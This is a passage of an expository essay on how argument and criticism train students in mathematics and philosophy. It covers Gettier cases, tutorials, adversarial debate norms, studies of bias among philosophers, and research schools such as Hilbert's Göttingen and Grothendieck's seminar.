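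The second result fits most inquiry-based classes better than the first does, because their instructors provide a planned sequence, feedback and some explanation. Evans and Dietrich, however, think such classes mostly resemble a different condition in the second set, in which learners had to generate rules or strategies themselves and did slightly worse than with other methods. Moore's students are harder to classify. They had neither guidance nor feedback while working alone on Theorem 15, but in class they had plenty of criticism and a teacher who had planned every step.

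All the classroom studies concern undergraduates, and none measured whether students later did good research. Doctoral students know much more, and Evans and Dietrich themselves recommend unfamiliar problems for people who have already learned a topic. By their reasoning, a few months of proving things unaided would suit doctoral students who had finished their coursework better than it would suit the newcomers Moore preferred.

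## How do philosophers train argument through objections?

Philosophy students, like Moore's topologists, learn to argue by defending their work against critics. But when one of Moore's students found a mistake in a classmate's proof, everyone could usually agree it was a mistake. An objection in philosophy nearly always has more than one reasonable reply, so students also have to learn to judge how much an objection establishes.

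### One round of objection

Someone first has to state a claim precisely enough for others to attack it. A critic works out what the claim depends on, picks the weakest part and tries to build a counterexample. The defender can then deny that the case is a counterexample, narrow the claim to avoid it, or give the claim up.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which the stopped clock seems to refute, shows how this works. The most famous attack on it, Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), is three pages long. Gettier took the definition to be that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

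The definition of knowledge as justified true belief makes four claims: that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification, and that the three together are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* discusses attacks on each. The truth requirement is fairly secure. People might have said in 2016 that they "knew" Hillary Clinton would win the presidential election, but it is easy to treat that as exaggeration. The belief requirement is slightly less secure. Colin Radford imagined a student who correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing, and concluded that the student knows the date without believing it. Justification seems necessary to rule out lucky guesses, such as correctly calling a coin toss. It is much less clear that the three conditions are enough, and Gettier attacked this claim.

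In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it.

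In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona.

Gettier also stated two assumptions that his cases need. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The other is that if you are justified in believing one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing the second too. Stating assumptions like this is a good habit for students to copy, because opponents can then see exactly what they would have to deny.

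### Three ways to reply

A defender could reject Gettier's first assumption. If nobody can be justified in believing a falsehood, Smith wasn't justified in believing that Jones would get the job, and the counterexample fails. Some philosophers hold this view, but it is hard to accept, because Smith had the word of the company's president and most people would say that was a good enough reason.

Others narrowed the definition by adding a fourth condition, that the person has not inferred the belief from anything false. This deals with both of Gettier's cases, since Smith reasoned from a false belief in each, that Jones would get the job in the first and that Jones owned a Ford in the second. But a condition designed for two cases may work only for cases like them. To test it, a student should look for a belief that is true by luck but was not inferred from anything.

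In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) described a counterexample. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, pointing out cows, tractors and barns. He doesn't know that he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. The barn he points to is real, but he would also have mistaken a façade for a barn. Henry simply sees the barn and doesn't reason from a false premise, so his belief meets the repaired definition of knowledge. Yet Goldman thought we would be strongly inclined to say that Henry doesn't know it is a barn.

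A defender of the repair might answer that Henry silently and falsely assumes that whatever looks like a barn in the area is a barn. But people rely on countless such assumptions, and some are bound to be false. If they all count as premises, the repaired definition will rule out much of what people ordinarily know.

Goldman's case also refuted his own theory from nine years earlier, that a person who knows a fact must have a belief caused by that fact. The real barn does cause Henry's belief. Goldman then proposed that people know something only if they can distinguish it from the relevant alternatives. Façades are a relevant alternative in Henry's district, but he asked whether they would still be relevant if the only ones were in Sweden, and left the question open.

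Ernest Sosa, another specialist on knowledge, instead said that Henry does know there is a barn in front of him but lacks a further, more reflective kind of knowledge. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues found some support for his view among members of the public, who tended to say that people in Henry's position do know, though less readily than in ordinary cases. Sosa had also suggested that people disagree about such examples because they imagine the details differently. But *Further insights on fake barn cases and intuition variation* reports that people's answers stayed consistent when researchers tried to fill in the details for them.

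This is awkward for anyone who teaches the case as a plain refutation. Philosophers may have noticed something about luck that other people miss, or they may have learned in graduate school which answer to give. A student who thinks Henry knows should be told that this view is respectable before deciding that philosophy isn't for them.

For decades, philosophers kept proposing new conditions for knowledge and finding counterexamples to them. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why, with a recipe for building a counterexample to any added condition that doesn't itself guarantee truth. The recipe starts with a justified false belief that meets the condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary, who has good eyesight, sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband. If her husband is also in the room, out of her sight, her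 belief that he is there is true, but she still doesn't know it.

Some philosophers have since stopped trying to define knowledge. Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is too basic to define in terms of belief and justification. Edward Craig asked instead what people use the concept for, and suggested that they use it to identify reliable informants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

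A student can still learn a lot from this failure. Gettier's cases show how a belief based on bad information can still be true by luck, and the barn case shows that a repair should be tested on examples unlike the ones that prompted it. Zagzebski's recipe is probably the most useful because it explains why a whole family of repairs fails. A student who can find that kind of explanation doesn't have to attack each new definition separately.

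### Prover and Skeptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks mathematical proof has the same origins as this sort of argument. *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (Dutilh Novaes, 2015) treats a proof as a dialogue between two imaginary people, Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then puts forward statements that are supposed to follow from them. Skeptic can offer a counterexample to any step, or ask for clarification if a step isn't convincing. If no step has a counterexample, Skeptic cannot stop Prover from reaching the conclusion.

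If Prover cared only about winning, large leaps would be the best tactic. Prover could ask Skeptic to grant the axioms of number theory and then immediately announce Fermat's Last Theorem. Skeptic could never produce a counterexample, because Wiles has proved the theorem, but nobody would understand why it is true. Prover and Skeptic therefore have to cooperate as well as compete. Skeptic asks for the missing steps, and Prover supplies enough of them to make the argument clear.

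This helps explain how mathematics students learn what counts as a proof. An advisor who asks whether an argument about multiples of 3 would also work for 4 is playing Skeptic and hinting at a counterexample. In these terms, Weber's mathematicians disagreed about the shorter proof because they weren't sure whether Skeptic was entitled to ask for the missing fact.

Published proofs contain only Prover's side. Dutilh Novaes replies that mathematicians have built Skeptic's job into the rules, since they expect every step to be immune to counterexamples and detailed enough for its readers. She also draws on historical work by Reviel Netz, who found traces of spoken debate in ancient Greek written proofs. A reader of her post objected that this might explain where proofs came from but not what they are now. If proofs aren't literally dialogues, the comparison may be only a useful way to think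 about them. She answered that a practice's origins influence its nature, and that a proof both is and is not a dialogue.

The reader's objection is fair, but a merely useful comparison would be enough for teaching. A student who imagines a tough but fair reader while writing will probably leave fewer bad gaps, whatever the Greeks did. Mathematicians also play the two parts in real life. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice*, applies the idea to peer review and collaboration.

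The comparison also shows why philosophers find it harder to finish an argument. In mathematics, Skeptic grants the axioms and normally can't take them back. Gettier needed his readers to grant that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. They could refuse, just as Sosa refused to grant that Henry lacks knowledge. Philosophers can reason perfectly from their premises and still lose the argument because somebody rejects a premise.

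### Where students meet objections

At Oxford, students start defending their written work as undergraduates, in regular meetings with a teacher known as tutorials. A student may attend alone, but the University of Oxford's *Personalised learning* says that two or three students normally attend. In a group this small, a student can't easily rely on somebody else's answer. In the humanities the work is usually an essay, which the student may read aloud. Ashwin's *Variation in Students' Experiences of the 'Oxford Tutorial'* cites figures from 1997 showing that students had about three tutorials a fortnight and spent about 13 hours preparing for each.

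But not all students think tutorials are for arguing. Ashwin analysed interviews with 28 undergraduates in various subjects and sorted their views of tutorials into four kinds. Eight saw the tutorial as a place where the tutor explains what they don't understand. Ten thought its purpose was to help them see the subject as the tutor does. Seven expected the tutor to help them form a new view of their own, and only three described an exchange in which both sides might change their minds. A psychology student in the third group remembered a tutor whose questions felt as if they had "forcibly rearranged the ideas in your head". A history student in the smallest group recalled a professor on his hands and knees among books and maps, trying to work out an answer that neither of them knew.

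The students were volunteers, and Ashwin warns against generalising from so few. In a later survey of 155 students at one Oxford college, those who saw tutorials in the last two ways were also more likely to report studying for understanding. These views may help students learn, or stronger students may find it easier to argue with a tutor. Tutors don't agree about the purpose either. In *Variation in academics' accounts of tutorials*, Ashwin (2006) found four different accounts of it among 20 Oxford academics. A tutor who wants students to defend their views should probably tell them so, because many will otherwise wait for the correct answer.

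A graduate seminar adds other students' objections. Suppose a student presents the repair that bars false premises. One classmate might raise the barn case, and another might ask why anyone wants a definition of knowledge at all. The student also learns which objections the rest of the class finds serious, though this can be misleading if the class takes its opinions from a dominant teacher.

At a philosophy colloquium, a visiting speaker gives a lecture and then answers questions from the audience. IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, a philosopher's account of these events, explains that the questions often matter more than the lecture, and that a serious conference may allow an hour for them. Questioners look for counterexamples, fallacies and ambiguities. Each exchange goes back and forth several times, and people may disagree afterwards about who won, or even about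 which moves were fair. Graduate students in the audience can watch experienced philosophers decide within seconds whether to reject a counterexample or narrow a claim.

Speed is also a disadvantage, since a quick answer may be a bad one. Comments on a draft give the student time to think. They also let the advisor check whether a reply to one objection has damaged another part of the argument, for example by changing the second chapter in a way that contradicts the fourth. Established philosophers rely on the same process. Goldman read an early version of his barn paper at a colloquium in Chapel Hill in 1972, took later versions to Cincinnati and several other departments, and thanked five people by name for their comments and criticism when he published it in 1976.

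At a thesis defence, the student faces examiners who have read the whole work and can fail it. They can expose a weakness that the student and advisor have both stopped noticing, but the defence comes very late. If an examiner finds a counterexample to the main claim, the student may have to rewrite years of work, so a good advisor looks for counterexamples long before the defence.

### Moulton's criticism

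All these settings reward people who can defend a position against opponents. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, first published in 1983, Moulton (2003) argues that philosophers had come to treat this as the only proper way to reason, an assumption she calls the Adversary Paradigm. On this view, the best test of any claim is the strongest possible opposition, and a philosopher's main job is to find counterexamples. Moulton objected to judging all philosophy by this method, not to using it sometimes.

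One of her complaints is that the method favours claims that are easy to defend, including some that are easy only because they are vague. A philosopher can spend most of a paper attacking other people's theories, then sketch an alternative and promise to work out the details later. Critics can't refute the sketch, because its author can treat any counterexample as a detail to settle later.

The search for a definition of knowledge provides an example. The proposal that knowledge is true belief that isn't accidental handles the cases of Smith and Henry, but partly because nobody has said what "accidental" means. Philosophers working in the adversarial style can still notice this problem, as Goldman did when he made the same complaint about a theory of Peter Unger's. They need to ask for clarification as well as look for counterexamples, as Dutilh Novaes's Skeptic does.

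Moulton also thought that arguing about one claim at a time was a poor way to assess a whole system of ideas. Critics have to grant most of what they reject to attack the rest, and defenders who lose one argument can find another for the same conclusion. Extreme opponents get too much attention as well. Philosophers write theories of knowledge for people who deny that anyone knows anything, and moral theories for people who care only about themselves, even if other questions are more interesting.

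Moulton's best example of the limits of counterexamples comes from a paper she admired, Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson asks you to imagine waking up connected to a violinist with a kidney disease, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. If you have the right to disconnect yourself, then abortion isn't necessarily wrong just because a fetus is a person. Moulton agreed that this was very effective against opponents who relied on that inference. But a woman deciding whether to have an abortion may also need to consider how she became pregnant, what she owes to other people and what life the child would have, and an example with all those features would just be another pregnancy. Thomson's counterexample therefore refutes one argument against abortion but leaves most of the woman's decision unresolved.

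Finally, Moulton argued that the method distorts the history of philosophy, because people read earlier philosophers as if they had all been answering opponents. She thought Socrates had been misread the most. In her reading, he wanted to shake people's confidence in their cherished beliefs so that they would think for themselves, and he looked for premises they would accept. This is closer to a good tutorial than to a contest before an audience, because he was trying to persuade the person in front of him.

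The usual story about Gettier gives her some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a convenient fiction that philosophers accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief for centuries until Gettier refuted it. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. In about 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already described a traveller who sees a mirage and then happens to find water under a rock at the same spot. A story in which one counterexample refutes one old theory is easier to teach, but it makes the method look more decisive than it was.

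Moulton wanted philosophers to ask which plausible premises would make an argument a good one, why the argument matters and how it fits with other beliefs, rather than only whether it is valid. An advisor can easily add these questions to a meeting about a draft. They do little to weaken the adversarial method, since an objection to the best version of an argument is more useful than an objection to a careless one.

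### Hostility and its remedies

Moulton's separate complaint about manners was that people mistake aggression for competence, although hostility makes it harder to think well or to persuade anyone. This puts women at a particular disadvantage. A woman may look weak if she is polite, but she may look unnatural if she is aggressive, because people are quicker to notice aggression in a woman and to find it unpleasant.

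Defenders of sharp questioning accept part of this. The philosopher writing for IAI admits that people who lack confidence end up as spectators, and that confidence is not closely related to insight. But he thinks discouraging hard questions would help famous speakers get away with bad arguments. He remembers a well-known scholar lecturing on how taking Nietzsche's philosophy seriously makes one's life unconventional. An undergraduate asked why, in that case, the speaker was a professor giving a conventional lecture. The professor called the question irrelevant, but everyone else could see its point. *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, a post on the blog In Due Course by a philosopher who finds many colleagues painful to be around, also defends the adversarial culture but regrets the kind of people it attracts.

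The undergraduate's question was sharp without being hostile, so departments may be able to keep the objections and change how people make them. Chalmers compiled rules for this in *guidelines for respectful, constructive, and inclusive philosophical discussion*. Participants should object to theses, not people, leave open the possibility of a reply, and stop pressing an objection before the speaker concedes. They may also build on the speaker's project instead of attacking it. The rules explicitly allow questions that might be unsophisticated.

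Other rules govern who gets to speak. After the talk, the audience takes a three-to-five-minute break, which gives slower thinkers time to form a question. The chair, rather than the speaker, then calls on people and gives priority to those who haven't spoken. Under an optional system, a raised hand means a new question and a raised finger means a follow-up to the current one. Under Rutgers University's *Civil discourse*, everyone in the university's philosophy community is similarly expected to observe basic norms of discussion.

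Chalmers's rules still allow anyone to present a devastating counterexample. The main risk is that a chair might treat a persistent but justified question as rude, especially when the speaker is famous. Chalmers partly allows for this by telling chairs to apply the rules flexibly and letting speakers ask chairs to suspend some of the rules. He describes the list as highly tentative, and it rests on philosophers' experience and suggestions, not on a trial.

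There is also little evidence about who is put off. Moulton argued from examples and collected no data on students. Bruce, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Oxford MChem Chemistry Tutorials*, interviewed students because women and men at Oxford were getting different chemistry degree results, and unconscious bias in tutorials was one suggested explanation. Interviews can show what makes a tutorial unpleasant, but not whether tutorials caused the gap. Chemistry tutorials may also differ considerably from philosophy ones.

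The mixed results from inquiry-based mathematics classes are more informative, though they also concern a different subject. They suggest that presenting work in public doesn't have to put women off, but that how much they take part matters. If philosophy is similar, the severity of objections may matter less than whether everyone gets a chance to make and answer them. A department could test this fairly easily by recording who speaks at its colloquia for a year before and a year after adopting Chalmers's rules.

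## Does philosophical training improve judgment?

Years of answering objections might make philosophy students reason better, resist irrelevant influences, or reach true conclusions more often. A student could improve in one way without the others, for instance by learning to argue well for a mistaken first impression. The evidence is fairly good for better reasoning, discouraging for resistance to irrelevant influences, and only indirect for reaching true conclusions. Most of it concerns undergraduates or judgments about stories a few sentences long, and none of it measures the quality of doctoral research.

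### Reasoning

Philosophy students have done well on American admissions tests since at least the 1980s, and departments advertise the fact. But this may be because good reasoners are more likely to choose philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed the research and found no strong evidence either way.

The following year they published a much larger study. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025) draws on surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. Students answered one survey when they arrived and another at the end of their final year. They reported their scores on the SAT, a test for university applicants. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and the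 LSAT, a law school admission test that mainly tests logic. Students who graduated from 2010 onwards instead rated their own intellectual habits, such as curiosity, in both surveys.

Philosophy attracted stronger students. A verbal SAT score one standard deviation higher was associated with 57% higher odds of majoring in it. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted the later results for students' scores at entry. After the adjustment, philosophy majors averaged 573 on the verbal GRE and other students 540, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. On the LSAT, philosophy majors averaged 157 and other students 155, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Philosophy majors ranked first among 57 majors on both tests. They also rated their intellectual habits 0.24 standard deviations higher than other students did, and their openness to other people's views 0.21 higher.

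Philosophy majors did no better than anyone else on the mathematical part of the GRE. This makes the other results more believable, because if philosophy attracted students who were going to improve at everything, they should have done better in mathematics too.

The averages would also be misleading if only the best philosophy students took the GRE and LSAT. Prinzing and Vazquez found that students with high SAT scores were more likely to take these tests, but that this tendency was no stronger in philosophy than in other fields.

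Other selection effects are harder to rule out. The SAT has no separate section on logic, so the adjustment may miss students who arrived unusually good at it. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and some may have planned on law school for years and prepared harder. Students who love arguing might have practised it whatever they studied. The self-ratings are even weaker evidence, because philosophy students may learn to describe themselves as open-minded without becoming so. Researchers would have to assign majors at random to settle the matter, and few students would accept that. Still, philosophy probably improves verbal reasoning somewhat, because a large gap remains after adjustment and selection would have to explain all of it.

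There is less evidence about graduate students. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a 2015 paper by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, mentions a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than several other groups, including schoolteachers. But the paper also cites a finding that 40 hours of lectures on formal logic did not make undergraduates any better at a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

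### Bias

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professional philosophers change their verdicts for reasons they would probably reject. Several of their experiments used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Philosophers disagree about whether the two acts are morally different, but their answers shouldn't depend on which case they read first.

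Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments. According to In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here*, they tested 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia on 17 dilemmas in different orders. Two of the dilemmas involved killing one person to save others, either by pushing the person in front of a runaway trolley (Push) or by diverting the trolley towards them (Switch). Of the philosophers, 73% rated the two acts equally good or bad if they read Push first, compared with 54% if they read Switch first. The figures for people outside academia were 68% and 53%. People who have just condemned pushing tend to condemn the switch as well, whereas people who have just approved of the switch still object to pushing.

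The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of achieving it, which would explain why pushing is worse. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. He suspected that many were choosing a principle to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced. If so, training in argument could make a bias harder to notice, because the philosopher would have a respectable reason for the verdict.

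The 2015 study replicated the effect on verdicts but not this second finding, for which the figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told to reflect on arguments for and against their first reaction and on other ways of describing the case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and on the trolley problems they took about twice as long as the others.

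This study also tested the effect of wording. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The same programmes can also be described by how many people will die, so that 600 die under the safe one. On the first problem of this kind they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, but 32% did when it was about people saved. Other academics shifted from 83% to 43%, so philosophers were no more resistant to the effect of wording.

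Reflection did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and neither did familiarity with the problems, claimed expertise in them, or a claim to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% treated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Other philosophers shifted less, from 42% to 52%, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

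The participants may have had better reasons than the experimenters assumed. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme more attractive. But people who read the words that way should do so every time, and the effect shrank on the second problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, but they still expect that the leading writers on the trolley problem would not change their answers.

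### The expertise defence

Before these experiments, philosophers could dismiss similar findings about the general public. Rini describes the argument in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. Laypeople's mistakes about physics or mathematics don't make us doubt physicists or mathematicians, so their unreliable reactions to moral cases shouldn't make us doubt trained philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count against this defence, but they cover only a few kinds of case.

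Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five effects. In one story, Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers. He can distract it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants judged whether Carl should make a noise that will result in the swimmers "being saved", and others judged whether he should make a noise that will result in the fisherman "being killed".

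Across the five stories, the changes influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not significant. In the individual stories, philosophers showed a clear effect only in a version of the disease problem, while laypeople showed one there and in the shark story. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that philosophers might have an advantage on particular problems, which researchers would have to identify one by one.

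Even that advantage is uncertain. When Schwitzgebel asked about the risk of chance findings from testing several effects, Wiegmann replied that the shark result would not survive a correction for multiple tests, though he would bet on it replicating. The study also casts doubt on an earlier report that philosophers' verdicts are biased by whether they imagine themselves or someone else acting, since neither group showed this effect.

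The same two researchers had earlier compared specialists in the theory of knowledge with laypeople. The specialists did better on a story about a coin flip: only 4% of them agreed that a girl knew the outcome, compared with 34% of laypeople. But on stories modelled on Goldman's fake barns, the specialists tended to say that the person did know, although according to reference works, philosophers broadly agree that he doesn't.

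Training may also improve a skill without removing the related bias. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a study in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring a word's associations when they didn't fit the context. But the philosophers were just as prone to the bias that this skill should have prevented.

One likely reason is that philosophers lack feedback. A philosopher who misjudges Push never finds out, whereas a chess player who misjudges a position may lose the game. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training people with feedback, or changing how a problem is presented to them, may work better than asking them to think harder. In a seminar, a teacher could give half the class Push first and the other half Switch first, then compare the answers before anyone defends them, so that students at least learn how much the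 order mattered.

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger to a dissertation. Participants in the 2015 study typically spent less than a minute on a trolley case unless told to reflect, and had nobody to argue with. A doctoral student spends years on a few cases and hears objections from people who encountered those cases in a different order. Nobody has tested whether this is enough to prevent order effects.

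### Experts who still disagree

If philosophical training led reliably to the truth, trained philosophers should increasingly agree. In 2020 David Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world to take a survey of their views, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. More than half a century after Gettier's paper, 24% of those who answered the question about knowledge still accepted or leaned towards defining knowledge as justified true belief. Another 32% preferred some other analysis, and 31% thought that no analysis of knowledge exists.

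On free will, 59% of respondents favoured compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. 19% thought people have free will but could not if earlier events determined everything, and 11% thought nobody has free will. In ethics, each of the three main theories had the support of between 31% and 37% of respondents, some of whom supported more than one.

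These divisions limit how reliable philosophers can be about such questions. Whichever answer about knowledge is correct, no more than about a third of respondents chose it. The divisions also change slowly. Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, and among people who took both, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points, though individual changes of mind in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

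Members of a seminar can certify that a student's argument is valid, that the student knows the main objections, and that the replies are consistent, but not that the conclusion is true. If two students defend opposite views of free will and each answers every objection well, both deserve to pass, even though at least one is wrong. A mathematics department could never properly accept proofs of two contradictory theorems. Approval of a philosophical conclusion also depends on who is judging it, and is weaker evidence that the conclusion is true if the judges all learned their views in the same department.

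Most philosophers nevertheless think their subject makes progress. In the 2020 survey, 42% said there had been a lot, 47% a little and 4% none. They have an interest in saying so, but progress is compatible with their disagreement, because people can discover that an argument fails without settling the question it was about. For instance, a philosopher who still hopes to define knowledge and one who has given up can both accept Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples.

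Agreement also matters less if philosophers mainly want to understand the alternatives. When respondents were asked for philosophy's most important aim, 56% named understanding and 42% named truth or knowledge, though they could name more than one. Of those who answered a question about disagreement, 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. On that view, an opponent's disagreement doesn't show that a student has reasoned badly.

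Philosophers do agree on some things. Nearly 80% of those surveyed accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it. Surveys of famous problems may also understate progress, because philosophers stop discussing a question once they have settled it.

The most useful verdicts for a student therefore come from people who reject the conclusion. If a committed opponent of compatibilism reads a chapter defending it and can't find a bad step, the student has good evidence that the argument is worth taking seriously, even if the opponent rejects one of its premises.

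## What happens when one teacher forms a whole school?

A research school is a group of researchers who share a teacher, a set of problems and standards of good work. Its students may never meet anyone who strongly disagrees with the school's views, because their teachers, classmates and examiners may all think alike. But research schools have trained many of the best mathematicians and philosophers, partly because the students learn from each other as well as from the teacher.

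Forming a school takes more than a great mind. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Bernhard Riemann worked at the German university of Göttingen in the 19th century. Hermann Weyl, in *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work* (1944), ranks them at least as high as his own teacher, David Hilbert, but notes that no school formed around either. A founder has to want company, and also needs more problems than one person can solve, a regular seminar, somewhere to publish, and enough students that they start teaching one another. Moore had most of these in Texas.

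### Hilbert's Göttingen

Hilbert came to Göttingen in 1895 and retired in 1930. Live Science's *How a German City Developed — And Then Lost — Generations of Math Geniuses* puts the number of his doctoral students at 76, or about two a year. In 1900 he presented 23 unsolved problems at a congress in Paris, and mathematicians far beyond Göttingen adopted them as a shared list. Weyl remembered somebody telling Hilbert that he had forced other mathematicians to consider his problems important.

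Weyl arrived at 18 and took Hilbert's course on the notion of number, most of which he didn't understand. He then took Hilbert's long report on algebraic numbers home for the summer and worked through it without knowing the basics. He called those the happiest months of his life.

Richard Courant, who earned his doctorate under Hilbert in 1910, described the school in a 1964 talk, *Reminiscences from Hilbert's Göttingen*. Göttingen professors had kept their distance from younger people, and Hilbert caused a scandal by playing billiards with junior lecturers. He took students on long walks in the woods to discuss mathematics and politics. He often prepared his lectures badly and got stuck in his own proofs, so the audience could watch him struggle with simple questions and work them out. Courant thought this more inspiring than a perfect lecture.

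When Hilbert and his friend Hermann Minkowski decided to learn some physics, they started a seminar on electromagnetism in which everybody had to give a talk. Minkowski developed his geometrical account of Einstein's special relativity there, week by week, in front of the students.

Hilbert took much less care over theses. He passed badly written ones to his assistants, who noticed that he didn't read the theses and so didn't read them either. Some of those he accepted were, in Courant's words, "impossibly wrong and silly". Two students got their degrees rather quickly after bringing liverwurst for Hilbert's dog. Others, such as Erhard Schmidt, wrote superb theses, but Hilbert didn't require it. He was strict only as an editor of *Mathematische Annalen*, where he rejected papers without sympathy. A paper in the *Annalen* was therefore much better evidence of a student's ability than a Göttingen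 doctorate.

Courant was talking informally about events up to 57 years earlier, so some of the stories are probably embellished. But he adored Hilbert and had no obvious reason to invent the unflattering ones. He also recalled that the group often learned an idea from someone, forgot the source and published a better version without credit. They called this "nostrification", from the Latin for "ours".

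The school did make room for disagreement. When Minkowski died in 1909, the faculty had trouble deciding between two candidates to replace him. They chose Edmund Landau, the less agreeable of the two, because they didn't want "yes" men. In 1921 Weyl publicly sided with L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who rejected some of the methods of proof that Hilbert valued most. Weyl still succeeded to Hilbert's chair nine years later. But after a quarrel with Brouwer over whether Germans should attend a congress in Bologna, Hilbert had him removed from the editorial board of the *Annalen*. A founder who controls the main journal can use it to punish opponents as well as to maintain standards.

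### Grothendieck's seminar

In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck ran a seminar on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. About a dozen students wrote theses with him. Much of their work contributed to his plan for proving André Weil's conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems.

In a conversation published as *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School*, one student, Luc Illusie, described how the seminar worked. It met on Tuesdays at 2:15 for an hour and a half, followed by tea. Grothendieck gave most of the talks. For the others, he prepared notes, often over the summer, and divided them among the speakers. He also had students write up what he said. Illusie knew no algebraic geometry when he joined in 1964, but Grothendieck told him to write up the first lecture.

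A month later Illusie nervously handed in about fifty pages. Grothendieck had once told another mathematician, who offered him ten, to come back when he had fifty. He covered students' drafts in pencilled corrections and then went through them with the students at his house. Illusie's sessions started at two in the afternoon, and he caught the last train back to Paris. Illusie found the corrections almost always right, even on points of French, but others hated them. John Coates, who later became Andrew Wiles's advisor, gave up writing one set of notes after they came back covered in changes.

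Writing up lectures taught students the subject and left a published record that mathematicians still use. Grothendieck was less successful at choosing thesis problems. He first asked Illusie for a very general version of a formula about products of spaces. Illusie soon got stuck because the formula needed tools that nobody had developed. In a conversation more than forty years later, Vladimir Drinfeld said he had been unable to find one of the necessary definitions in the literature.

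Illusie meanwhile worked on the seminar with another student, Pierre Berthelot, who proved a result that Grothendieck had wanted but didn't know how to prove. Late in 1967 Illusie started on new questions from Grothendieck about how geometrical objects can be deformed. He had his main results within months and finished the thesis in two years. The first problem might have ended his career if he had been on a three-year grant, but it did him little harm because he had held a paid research post since 1963 and French theses could take seven or eight years.

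Other students also had trouble with the topics Grothendieck gave them. Lucile Bégueri-Poitou received a hard and thankless one and stopped working with him. Monique Hakim finished hers, but didn't enjoy it and moved to quite different mathematics. Michel Raynaud seems to have disliked his topic too, and impressed Grothendieck by finding another one himself. Illusie thought these had been good topics for Grothendieck but not for students. An advisor with a grand plan may assign the problems that come next in it, whether or not a beginner can solve them.

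### Twardowski in Lwów

Kazimierz Twardowski, who had studied under Franz Brentano in Vienna, became professor of philosophy in Lwów (then in Austria-Hungary, now Lviv, Ukraine) in 1895. *Methods and Principles of Philosophical Education in the Lvov-Warsaw School* (Brożek, Grądzka and Nowicki, 2024) reports that he supervised nearly 50 doctorates in 35 years, a third of them by women, and that the school had more than 150 members in its first two generations. The membership figure is generous because it includes his students' students.

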